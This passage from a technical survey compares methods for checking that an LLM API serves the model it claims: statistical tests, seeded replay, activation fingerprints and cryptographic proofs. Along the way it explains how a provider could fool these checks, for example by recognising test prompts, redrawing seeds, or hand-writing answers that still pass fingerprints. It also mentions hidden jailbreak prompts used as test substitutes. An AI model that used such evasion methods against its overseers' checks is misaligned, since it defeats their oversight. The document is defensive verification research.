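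Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) faced this cost in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, where they tried to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They repeated each prompt 100 times for most open models but only 10 times in the tests that included commercial ones. With 10 repeats, a word that the model produces 2 per cent of the time usually doesn't appear, so its estimated probability is zero. They therefore gave each word partial credit when the model produced a word of similar meaning. This improved their results, but it also gives a positive probability to words that the model never produces. If the method were used to measure divergence, the size of a large log ratio would then depend on the smoothing, as it does with a probability floor.

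### Tracking log-probabilities over time

A cheaper question is whether the model behind an API has changed since an earlier date. Comparing log-probabilities directly doesn't work, because the same request rarely returns exactly the same values. Other customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each returned value as a random draw and compare averages:

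1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its list of top log-probabilities. Repeat this to collect several samples from each of the two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one list, give it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.
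4. Shuffle the samples between the periods many times and repeat step 3. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The evaluation used 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Some had been fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, and others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. With ten samples on each side, the method's AUC was 0.915. AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. Scoring answers to 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, and model equality testing, a test on whole completions, gave 0.670.

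The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. It and the other methods had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which uses fewer resources and restricts how the weights can change. After one step, a LoRA update to the smallest model was about 3,000 times smaller than an ordinary one.

Hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for the algebra questions. These figures are for one sample per prompt each hour, so collecting the ten samples for a test takes ten hours.

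An AUC does not give the rate of false alarms in use. A test at the 5 per cent level, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule to monitor 189 live endpoints. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. None were confirmed. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

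A provider could recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it with the old model, or refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

### Prompts where two tokens tie

In February 2026, the same group published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues), which describes a method that needs no log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the model's most likely next token. At temperature τ, the odds between two tokens are e^(g/τ), where g is the gap between their log-probabilities at temperature 1.

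If a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.001 between the logits of two tied tokens, the split at temperature 1 moves from 50/50 to 50.025/49.975. The KL divergence is about 0.0000001 nats, too small to detect with any affordable sample. At temperature 0.0001, the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model returns the same token nearly every time and a few requests reveal the change. The paper proves that, as the temperature falls to zero, small changes become easier to detect at a tie and harder to detect elsewhere.

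Ties would almost never occur in exact arithmetic, but real systems round numbers and run on noisy hardware, so near-ties behave like ties. To find prompts that produce them, the researchers sent random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that gave more than one answer. They recorded 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, then sent each prompt three times in every later check.

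The simplest rule is to flag a change when one set of answers contains a token that the other lacks. With two tied tokens, a single prompt raises a false alarm in about 25 per cent of checks, because three later answers can all agree by chance. If the model has collapsed to one token, the rule almost never misses it, because a miss would require all 50 reference answers to be that token. Using several prompts reduces false alarms, since all five prompts give three matching answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. In practice, Chauvin and colleagues averaged a distance between the old and new answers over the five prompts and chose a threshold for it.

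With 15 requests per check, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87.

Border inputs were found on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to a completely different one. The method doesn't work if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the verifier cannot see the first token.

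Either method can raise an alarm over a change far too small to matter for safety, as with the 0.001 gap. Comparing an API with its own past also cannot show that it started with the claimed model, so the verifier needs a reference for that model to check this.

### Comparing whole completions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare completions from an API with completions from the published weights. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is large when outputs are more similar within each sample than between the two:

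1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and draw about ten completions of each from the API and from the reference, with the same sampling settings.
2. Score the similarity of two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Compute the squared MMD from these scores.
4. Find out how large this number would be if the two distributions were equal, either by computing it for many pairs of samples from the reference or by shuffling the completions between the two samples. Reject equality if the real value is in the top 5 per cent.

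The verifier needs samples from a trusted copy of the model, but it doesn't need probabilities from the copy or the API. A trusted host can supply the samples if the model is too large to run locally. The most expensive audit of a commercial endpoint cost $0.93.

Counting matching positions makes the test sensitive with few samples. A similarity score that counts only identical completions would eventually detect any difference, but 250 long completions may not contain a repeat. However, counting matching positions misses some differences at any sample size. Suppose the reference returns AA or BB with equal probability, and the API returns AB or BA with equal probability. Each position is A half the time under both, so the MMD is exactly zero, although the KL divergence is infinite.

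A test's power is the probability that it rejects equality when the distributions differ. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save money, and some add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 250 completions of 50 tokens from each distribution, the median power against such changes was 77.4 per cent, but it varied widely by model.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | False alarms |
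|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The test also had more than 50 per cent power to detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test detected nearly every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

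Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched the published weights at either full or half precision, and 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, was as far from the published model, measured by MMD, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

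A large MMD doesn't always reflect a meaningful change, because the score compares outputs position by position. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" match at two positions out of three, while "the cat sat" and "so the cat sat" match at none. A later audit found this problem with Hugging Face's service, which left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged the service's Mistral model every time, but only 21 per cent of the time after the auditors restored the space.

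### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran that audit for *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own method sends each prompt to the API only once, so its requests look like ordinary traffic:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations with a chatbot and get one answer to each from the API.
2. Run the reference model locally, with the same sampling settings, and draw 100 answers to each prompt.
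3. Score every answer, including the API's, with the reference model. For each token, find its rank in the reference's next-token distribution, where 1 is the most likely token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks, so an answer whose tokens rank 1, 1 and 4 scores 0.46.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the reference answers that score below the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the API's answer beats 73 of the 100, the result is 0.73.
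5. Check whether the 100 results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test does this by sorting them and adding up the squared gaps between the sorted values and evenly spaced ones.

If the API serves the reference model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any place in the order. If the results cluster near 1, the API's answers contain too many tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

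The verifier must hold the reference weights, because step 3 needs the rank of every token. This limits the method to open-weight models, or to verifiers who have a private copy.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest provider might divert only some requests to another model. They measured power at every diversion rate from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged the results. A test that could not detect the change would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate. They gave both tests 100 API answers of at most 30 tokens each.

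| Substitute for the claimed model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

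The jailbreak prompts were hidden instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. Both tests detected them far more reliably than they detected 8-bit weights, which is encouraging because a jailbreak is the more dangerous change. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and it usually did best when the substitute was a different model.

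The test can miss large differences because it reduces each answer to one number and pools all the prompts. Suppose the API returns only answers from the lower half of the reference's scores on half the prompts, and only answers from the upper half on the rest. The pooled results are perfectly even, but the API is ln 2 (0.69 nats) from the reference on every prompt. A provider is unlikely to do this by accident, but the researchers did not test their method against a provider who knows how it works and diverts requests accordingly.

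### When only some requests go to another model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well the available methods would serve a customer with a dishonest provider. They mixed answers from 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals and applied the MMD test. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test found a difference about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit weights less than 20 per cent of the time, even when all the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

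The drop occurs because, when a provider diverts a share s of requests, the squared MMD is s² times its value for full substitution. At 20 per cent, the squared MMD is 25 times smaller, so the verifier needs about 25 times as many completions for the same power. At 1 per cent, it needs about 10,000 times as many.

The KL divergence falls much more slowly. When the substitute is far from the reference, it falls roughly in proportion to s, the share of requests diverted. If 1 per cent of requests go to a model 270 nats away, Kishino and colleagues' median for fine-tuning, the KL divergence is about 2.7 nats, which is enough to matter for a safety budget.

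Partial diversion can also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks.

Cai and colleagues found weaknesses in every alternative that relies on software:

- **Text classifiers.** Classifiers trained to separate a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reported about 98 per cent for telling different models apart.
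- **Asking the model what it is.** Models usually gave their family name and developer correctly, but fewer than 5 per cent of answers about size or precision were reliable. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer.
- **Benchmark scores.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.
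- **Exact matching.** With greedy decoding, an honest API should give the same answer as a local copy. Across 100 prompts and several providers, no answer matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.
- **Log-probabilities.** These gave the strongest signal, but they fluctuate between systems, and a provider can withhold them.

They concluded that no software-only method reliably exposes a determined provider. They considered trusted hardware the most robust option. It can attest to the code and weights it runs, and in their test it cut throughput under heavy load by less than 3 per cent, but providers have to adopt it. Verifiers can also remove much of the sampling noise by fixing the random seed, but this too needs the provider's cooperation.

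### Why a pass is not a certificate

All these tests assume that P and Q are equal and reject that assumption only if the data are unlikely under it. A pass can mean that the distributions are the same, that the test is too weak, or that the difference lies outside the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, used model equality testing alongside another identification method. It warns against reading a pass as proof of faithful service, because the test covers only the evaluated samples.

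A pass can be weak evidence that the API is serving the genuine model. With Gemma 2 9B, the MMD test passed the genuine model 94 per cent of the time and the 4-bit copy 88 per cent of the time. A verifier who thought the two equally likely beforehand would still think there was a 48 per cent chance of the 4-bit copy after a pass. With Llama 3.1 70B, the test almost always rejected the 4-bit copy, so a pass would be strong evidence against that substitution, but still weak evidence against a change that the test rarely detects.

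An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the distance between P and Q is at least some margin. In practice, the verifier declares them close only if a high-confidence upper bound on the distance is below that margin. More samples make it easier for an honest provider to pass, whereas in an ordinary equality test they make it harder, because harmless rounding differences eventually become detectable.

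For the rank test, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a bound. Let F(r) be the true probability that a result from step 4 is at most r, and let the distance be the largest gap between F(r) and r. With n prompts and 95 per cent confidence, F is within √(ln 40/(2n)) of the observed curve. This margin is 0.136 for 100 prompts, ignoring the error from using only 100 reference answers per prompt. Diverting a share s of requests to any other model changes F(r) by at most s. So even if the results on 100 prompts are spread perfectly evenly, they cannot rule out that the provider diverts 13 per cent of requests. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take at least 18,000 answers from the API.

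A verifier cannot establish a margin in nats from samples alone, because no finite sample gives an upper bound on KL(P||Q) without further assumptions. If the API returns accurate log-probabilities for the sampled tokens, and these account for the sampling settings, the verifier can get the weaker guarantee that leaves out a small fraction of outputs. This guarantee is not a certificate, because the verifier has to trust the provider's numbers.

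The margin has to be larger than the differences between honest systems, which a verifier can measure by running the reference on several kinds of hardware, and smaller than any change that would undermine the safety argument. The test prompts have to come from the same distribution as the prompts that matter, and the provider must be unable to recognise them. If the provider can recognise them, it can serve the genuine model to the verifier and a different one to everyone else, and the verifier won't detect this however many samples it takes.

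## Replaying a generation with a shared random seed

Statistical tests of an API need many answers because an honest provider can return many different answers to the same prompt. A shared seed removes most of this variation. A language model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and more probable tokens have higher logits. The process is random only when the serving program picks a token, so a verifier who has the weights, the sampling settings and the seed can work out which token the provider should have picked.

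### Gumbel-max sampling

Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max sampling. The program first applies any top-k or top-p filter, then adds random noise to each remaining logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise for a token is −T ln(−ln u), where T is the temperature and u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their logits are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, and T is 1.

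| Token | Logit | u from the seed | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.511 | 0.4 | 0.087 | −0.423 |
| B | −1.204 | 0.8 | 1.500 | 0.296 |
| C | −2.303 | 0.5 | 0.367 | −1.936 |

Token B has the highest total, so it is selected, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same logits and seed also gets B. Over many random seeds, B is selected 30 per cent of the time. The token with the highest total is the one with the smallest value of −ln(u)/p, where p is the token's probability and u is its random number between 0 and 1. These values are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/p, so B's is the smallest with probability 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3.

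### Why a replay can differ

Two runs of the same model on the same text often give slightly different logits because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the order of addition changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels (the GPU programs for operations such as matrix multiplication) split up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same request can therefore give different results depending on how busy the server is, which the user cannot control. Many people had blamed the parallel parts of a GPU for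 finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

He tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 distinct answers instead of one. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

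Different GPU types and software versions also change the arithmetic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a source of variation specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. If a sub-network has limited capacity, other users' tokens can affect where a token goes. *Defeating Nondeterminism* treats a single run as repeatable when the batch is the same. However, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that the default attention kernel on Nvidia's H100 GPU gave different answers to the same prompt even when it was the only request in the batch. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that batches cause the same problem in image generators, and it identifies no fix that has been evaluated for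 them.

A single changed token can change the rest of an answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further matching stretch. One rounding error may therefore make a verifier's regenerated answer very different from the provider's.

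### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

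vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar one for SGLang, another open-source serving program. Gond and colleagues measured what happens when only one user needs it. Eleven ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second in total. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415.

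Several systems from 2026 reduce this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and reports negligible overhead for generating text. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast kernels, then recompute it in fixed-size windows and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Qi and colleagues keep the shape of the batch fixed. One version of their method added 0.5 to 0.8 per cent to the running time of ordinary batching and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It guarantees identical results only for one batch size on one installation.

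*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes work as claimed. The test most relevant to a verifier compares the logits from writing a text token by token, as a provider does, with those from reading the finished text in one pass, as a verifier does. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave exactly equal logits at all 384 positions. On Gemma 3 4B, it did so at only 5 or 192 positions, depending on the attention kernel. SGLang's deterministic mode matched at 384 or 3 positions on Llama and at 5 or 3 on Gemma. Unequal logits often still lead to the same token, so the text is affected less than these counts suggest.

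Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supply a machine-checked proof that it is repeatable, given stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. The proof does not show that the outputs are correct, since an engine that always returned zeros would also be repeatable. Vosti runs on one GPU, does not support mixture-of-experts models and is not guaranteed to be repeatable across different hardware. If a provider and a verifier had identical installations, the verifier could recompute the text once and require an exact match, but otherwise the verifier has to tolerate some rounding error.

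### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) for this case. The verifier never generates a new text:

1. The provider and verifier agree on the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed, and the provider generates an answer.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. Reading a text this way is often three to five times as fast as writing it.
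3. At each position, the verifier applies the same filters, adds the same noise and finds the winning token.
4. The score is the winner's total minus the claimed token's total. It is zero if they are the same token and infinite if the verifier's filters exclude the claimed one. The verifier caps very large scores.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from installations known to be honest.

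Because the verifier reads the provider's own text, a mismatch at one token does not affect the comparison at later positions. In the three-token example, the score is 0 if the provider claims B and 0.72 if it claims A, which is too large for a rounding error of 0.001 to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B. They report that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. The rate ranged from 95 to nearly 100 per cent across the honest installations, and was lowest when different software had generated the text. But 76 to 85 per cent of tokens matched even when the verifier used the wrong seed, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that the noise doesn't change the choice. The verifier therefore learns much more from the size of the gaps than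 from a count of matches.

The results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models, show how many tokens it takes to detect each kind of change. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
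| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A verifier who can accept false alarms in at most 1 per cent of cases needs more data. With that limit, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.0000 at 1,000. Token-DiFR also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the distributional tests mostly missed.

The seed makes the test harder to fool. A provider could serve a 4-bit copy and lower its temperature until its answers have the same average log-probability as the genuine model's. This defeated a test that used only log-probabilities, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

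Different hardware weakened the results mainly for the mixture-of-experts model. When the honest scores came from two GPU types, the average score no longer reliably detected the change in temperature or a simulated bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1 per cent of the time. Counting only the rarest, largest gaps restored detection of the bug at 10,000 tokens. When Hugging Face's software served this model, the honest gaps were about as large as those from 8-bit working memory, so the main analysis excluded that installation. A verifier has to decide which differences count as noise, and accepting more kinds of installation makes small changes harder to detect.

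A test at temperature zero needs no seed, because the provider should always pick the top token. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five commercial services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the published model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three were further from the published model, but two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the genuine model only at temperature zero.

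For ordinary requests, the provider must accept a seed and disclose its sampling code. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them, but they propose that the provider record how it chose each token so that the verifier can repeat the choice.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Almost any alteration to a model slightly changes its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each token. This makes activations useful when the provider and verifier agree on the tokens, which then give little evidence of an alteration. Activation-DiFR uses a shared random matrix to compress the activations into a few numbers, a fingerprint that the provider sends with the answer. The verifier computes its own fingerprint from the same text and measures the distance between the two. For Qwen3-30B,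 two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

The provider has to send extra data, and the amount depends on the hardware. Detecting 8-bit working memory with an AUC of 0.9999 took less than half a byte per token when both parties used the same type of GPU, and 30 bytes per token when they did not. An earlier scheme, *TOPLOC* (2025), builds its fingerprint from the largest activations in the model's final layer and reports perfect detection of changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed a competing method, object that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses a single threshold for all models. When they trained a classifier for each model, they could also detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's fingerprints within a few tokens.

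A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text. If an employee of the provider writes a harmful answer by hand and runs it through the genuine model to collect the activations, a verifier who runs the same text through the same model gets the same fingerprint. LOGIC, which sends the twenty highest log-probabilities at some positions instead of activations, has the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues' test results are consistent with this: with false alarms held below 1 per cent, Activation-DiFR scored 0.51 at detecting either a wrong seed or a wrong temperature, barely better than guessing.

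Fingerprints therefore don't limit the divergence, but they remove the financial reason to serve a cheaper model, since a provider must run the genuine model to produce them.

### From replay to a bound on divergence

The gap that Token-DiFR measures can limit the divergence. Let Q be the distribution that the verifier's copy would sample from with the agreed settings. Suppose the provider does not choose the seed, and the verifier accepts a text only if every token's total is within a margin m of the winner's. A bound then follows from four steps, derived here:

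1. A token's total is within m of the winner's exactly when the token would win if its logit were m higher.
2. Raising its logit by m multiplies its weight in the sampling by e^(m/T). A token with probability q is therefore acceptable for at most a fraction q × e^(m/T) of seeds.
3. The noise at each position is independent of the noise at the others. A whole text x of L tokens is therefore acceptable with probability at most Q(x) × e^(Lm/T).
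4. The provider can return x only if it is acceptable, so P(x) is at most Q(x) × e^(Lm/T).

In the three-token example with m = 0.1, token C is acceptable for 10.9 per cent of seeds instead of 10 per cent. The density ratio per token is at most e^(m/T), and the max-divergence over the whole text is at most Lm/T. These bounds hold even if the provider knows all the noise in advance and plans its text around it, because step 3 covers complete texts. They assume that the program's pseudorandom numbers are truly random. If Q is itself an optimised model, its own max-divergence from the base must be added to the whole-text bound.

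At m = 0.1 and T = 1, the limit for 1,000 tokens is 100 nats, far too loose to rule out any harm. The verifier can tighten it by also limiting how many tokens may differ from the winner. A token is acceptable without being the winner for at most a fraction q × (e^(m/T) − 1) of seeds. If at most k tokens may differ, adding up the cases gives

max-divergence ≤ ln Σ C(L, j) × (e^(m/T) − 1)^j, summed over j from 0 to k,

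where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of L.

| Tokens allowed to differ, out of 1,000 | Limit at m = 0.1 and T = 1, nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 31.5 |
| Any number | 100 |

Ten differences of 0.1 give a bound of 31.5 nats rather than 1, because the provider can choose where to use them. With one difference allowed, a harm that Q produces once in a million draws can become at most about 106 times as common. With ten, the bound no longer limits how common that harm can become.

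Honest providers would often fail such a check. Llama 3.1 8B's text differed from the replay at six or seven tokens per thousand, even on the same type of GPU. About one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.12, and one in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9. The verifier's filters also excluded about one token in 2,500, which gives an infinite score. This happens when rounding moves a token across the edge of the top-k or top-p set, which probably also causes the largest finite gaps. Sampling without truncation would remove the infinite scores.

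Token-DiFR handles these exceptions by capping the scores and averaging them, which gives up the bound. With a cap at the 99.9th percentile of the honest scores, which the researchers found worked well for quantisation, a token that Llama would never produce counts about as much as a gap of 0.12. A low average over 10,000 tokens is good evidence that the provider generally runs the right model, but one short answer could still have come from somewhere else. A useful bound for a single answer requires a nearly exact replay, so the provider and verifier must be able to reproduce each other's inference.

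The bound also depends on the sampling method. Hugging Face's software draws a single random number between 0 and 1, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. If the verifier tolerates an error of 0.001 in that number, a token with probability one in a million becomes acceptable for up to about 0.2 per cent of seeds, 2,001 times as often as it should be. With Gumbel-max sampling and a margin of 0.1, the same token becomes acceptable at most 11 per cent more often than it should be.

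## Proofs and public randomness for third-party checks

Replaying an answer from a shared seed works only for a verifier who has the weights. The customers of a closed model do not have them, and neither does a regulator who wants to check a single answer. Such an outsider needs evidence on four points:

- The provider ran the model it declared.
- It computed the next-token probabilities correctly.
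- It drew every token by the declared sampling rule.
- It did not choose the random numbers to get an answer it preferred.

The last point is easy to overlook, because a provider can satisfy the other three exactly and still select its outputs.

### Commitments, verifiable random functions and beacons

A commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to a key, a provider joins the key to a random number called a salt and publishes a hash of the two. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash or find a second key that gives the same one. If the provider later reveals the key and the salt, anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. For large data such as weights, the provider hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With a million pieces, the provider can prove that a revealed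 piece belongs to the tree by supplying 20 hashes.

A commitment to weights does not show that they are the weights someone tested, as Lim and Yong (2026) also note in *Seal, Then Sample*. Whoever measures the divergence from the base therefore has to measure it on the committed weights.

A verifiable random function has a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute the output for any input, along with a proof that anyone can check using the public key. Each input has only one valid output, and nobody without the secret key can predict it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a function to assign work in a network of computers. A scheduler applies it to a hash of the request, so anyone can check that the scheduler did not pick a favoured machine. The function removes the choice of output only when the input is fixed, because a scheduler who could reword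 the request would get a new draw each time.

A public randomness beacon publishes a fresh random value at set times. Nobody can predict the value, and everyone sees the same one. The parties have to agree in advance which round they will use, since a provider who could choose among 1,000 past rounds could pick the one that gives the most favorable result.

### Fixing the seed before anyone sees the answer

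These tools can be combined so that the provider gets one seed per request:

1. The provider commits to its weights and sampling settings and publishes the public key of a verifiable random function.
2. The client sends a prompt with a nonce, a fresh random number used only once.
3. The provider applies the function to the prompt and nonce. The output is the seed.
4. The provider generates the answer from that seed and returns it with the function's proof.
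5. The verifier checks the proof, then checks that the seed leads to the answer. A verifier with the weights can replay the sampling, and one without them needs a proof of the computation.

The provider must fix its key before it sees the nonce. Otherwise, it could try 1,000 keys and keep the one that gave the best answer. Predictable nonces, such as 1, 2 and 3, would let it run this search in advance for prompts it expects.

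A client's nonce does not protect a regulator if the client and the provider work together, because they could try 1,000 nonces and show only the answer they like. A beacon prevents this if the client first records the request in a public log and the seed includes the next beacon value. The regulator can then count the logged requests to find the n in best-of-n.

The provider can also discard an answer it dislikes and report an error. If the client retries with a new nonce, the provider gets another draw. If the provider answers a fraction w of the attempts at a prompt, the max-divergence from honest sampling is at most ln(1/w), as with rejection sampling. This is 0.01 nats for w = 0.99 and 2.3 nats for w = 0.1. The client can prevent this by keeping the same nonce for every retry.

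### What seed redrawing can achieve

Suppose the provider chooses the seed itself. It draws 1,000 seeds, generates an answer from each, and releases one answer with its seed. The answer passes replay because the provider used the declared model, arithmetic and sampling rule, and the released seed reproduces every token. But the provider is running best-of-1,000, which can move its outputs up to ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the declared distribution.

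Redrawing takes much less computation when the provider already knows which text it wants. Suppose the model gives each token of a 20-token text a probability of e^(−1), or about 0.37. An honest provider would return that text once in about 485 million answers. A dishonest one can run the model on the text once and store the logits. For each new seed, it then generates only the Gumbel noise and checks whether sampling picks the wanted tokens. Most seeds fail at the first token or two, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hardware that generates ten billion random numbers per second, the search takes about an hour.

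The seed's length sets the only formal limit. A 256-bit seed has 2^256 possible values, so counting draws gives a bound of 177 nats. In practice, the limit is how much computing power the provider is willing to use.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret input, such as a set of weights, leads to a stated result, without revealing the secret. Earlier systems were slow, with zkLLM taking 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 13B. FlashProve, which Rinberg, Allain and colleagues released in 2026, is the most efficient full system known to Song (2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Song reports that it proved a run of a 400-billion-parameter model and took about 72 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. It supports greedy decoding and sampling from a fixed seed.

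*Sable* (2026) gives exact proofs for models with public weights. Its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and do not hide the weights. A provider that used such proofs for a closed model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

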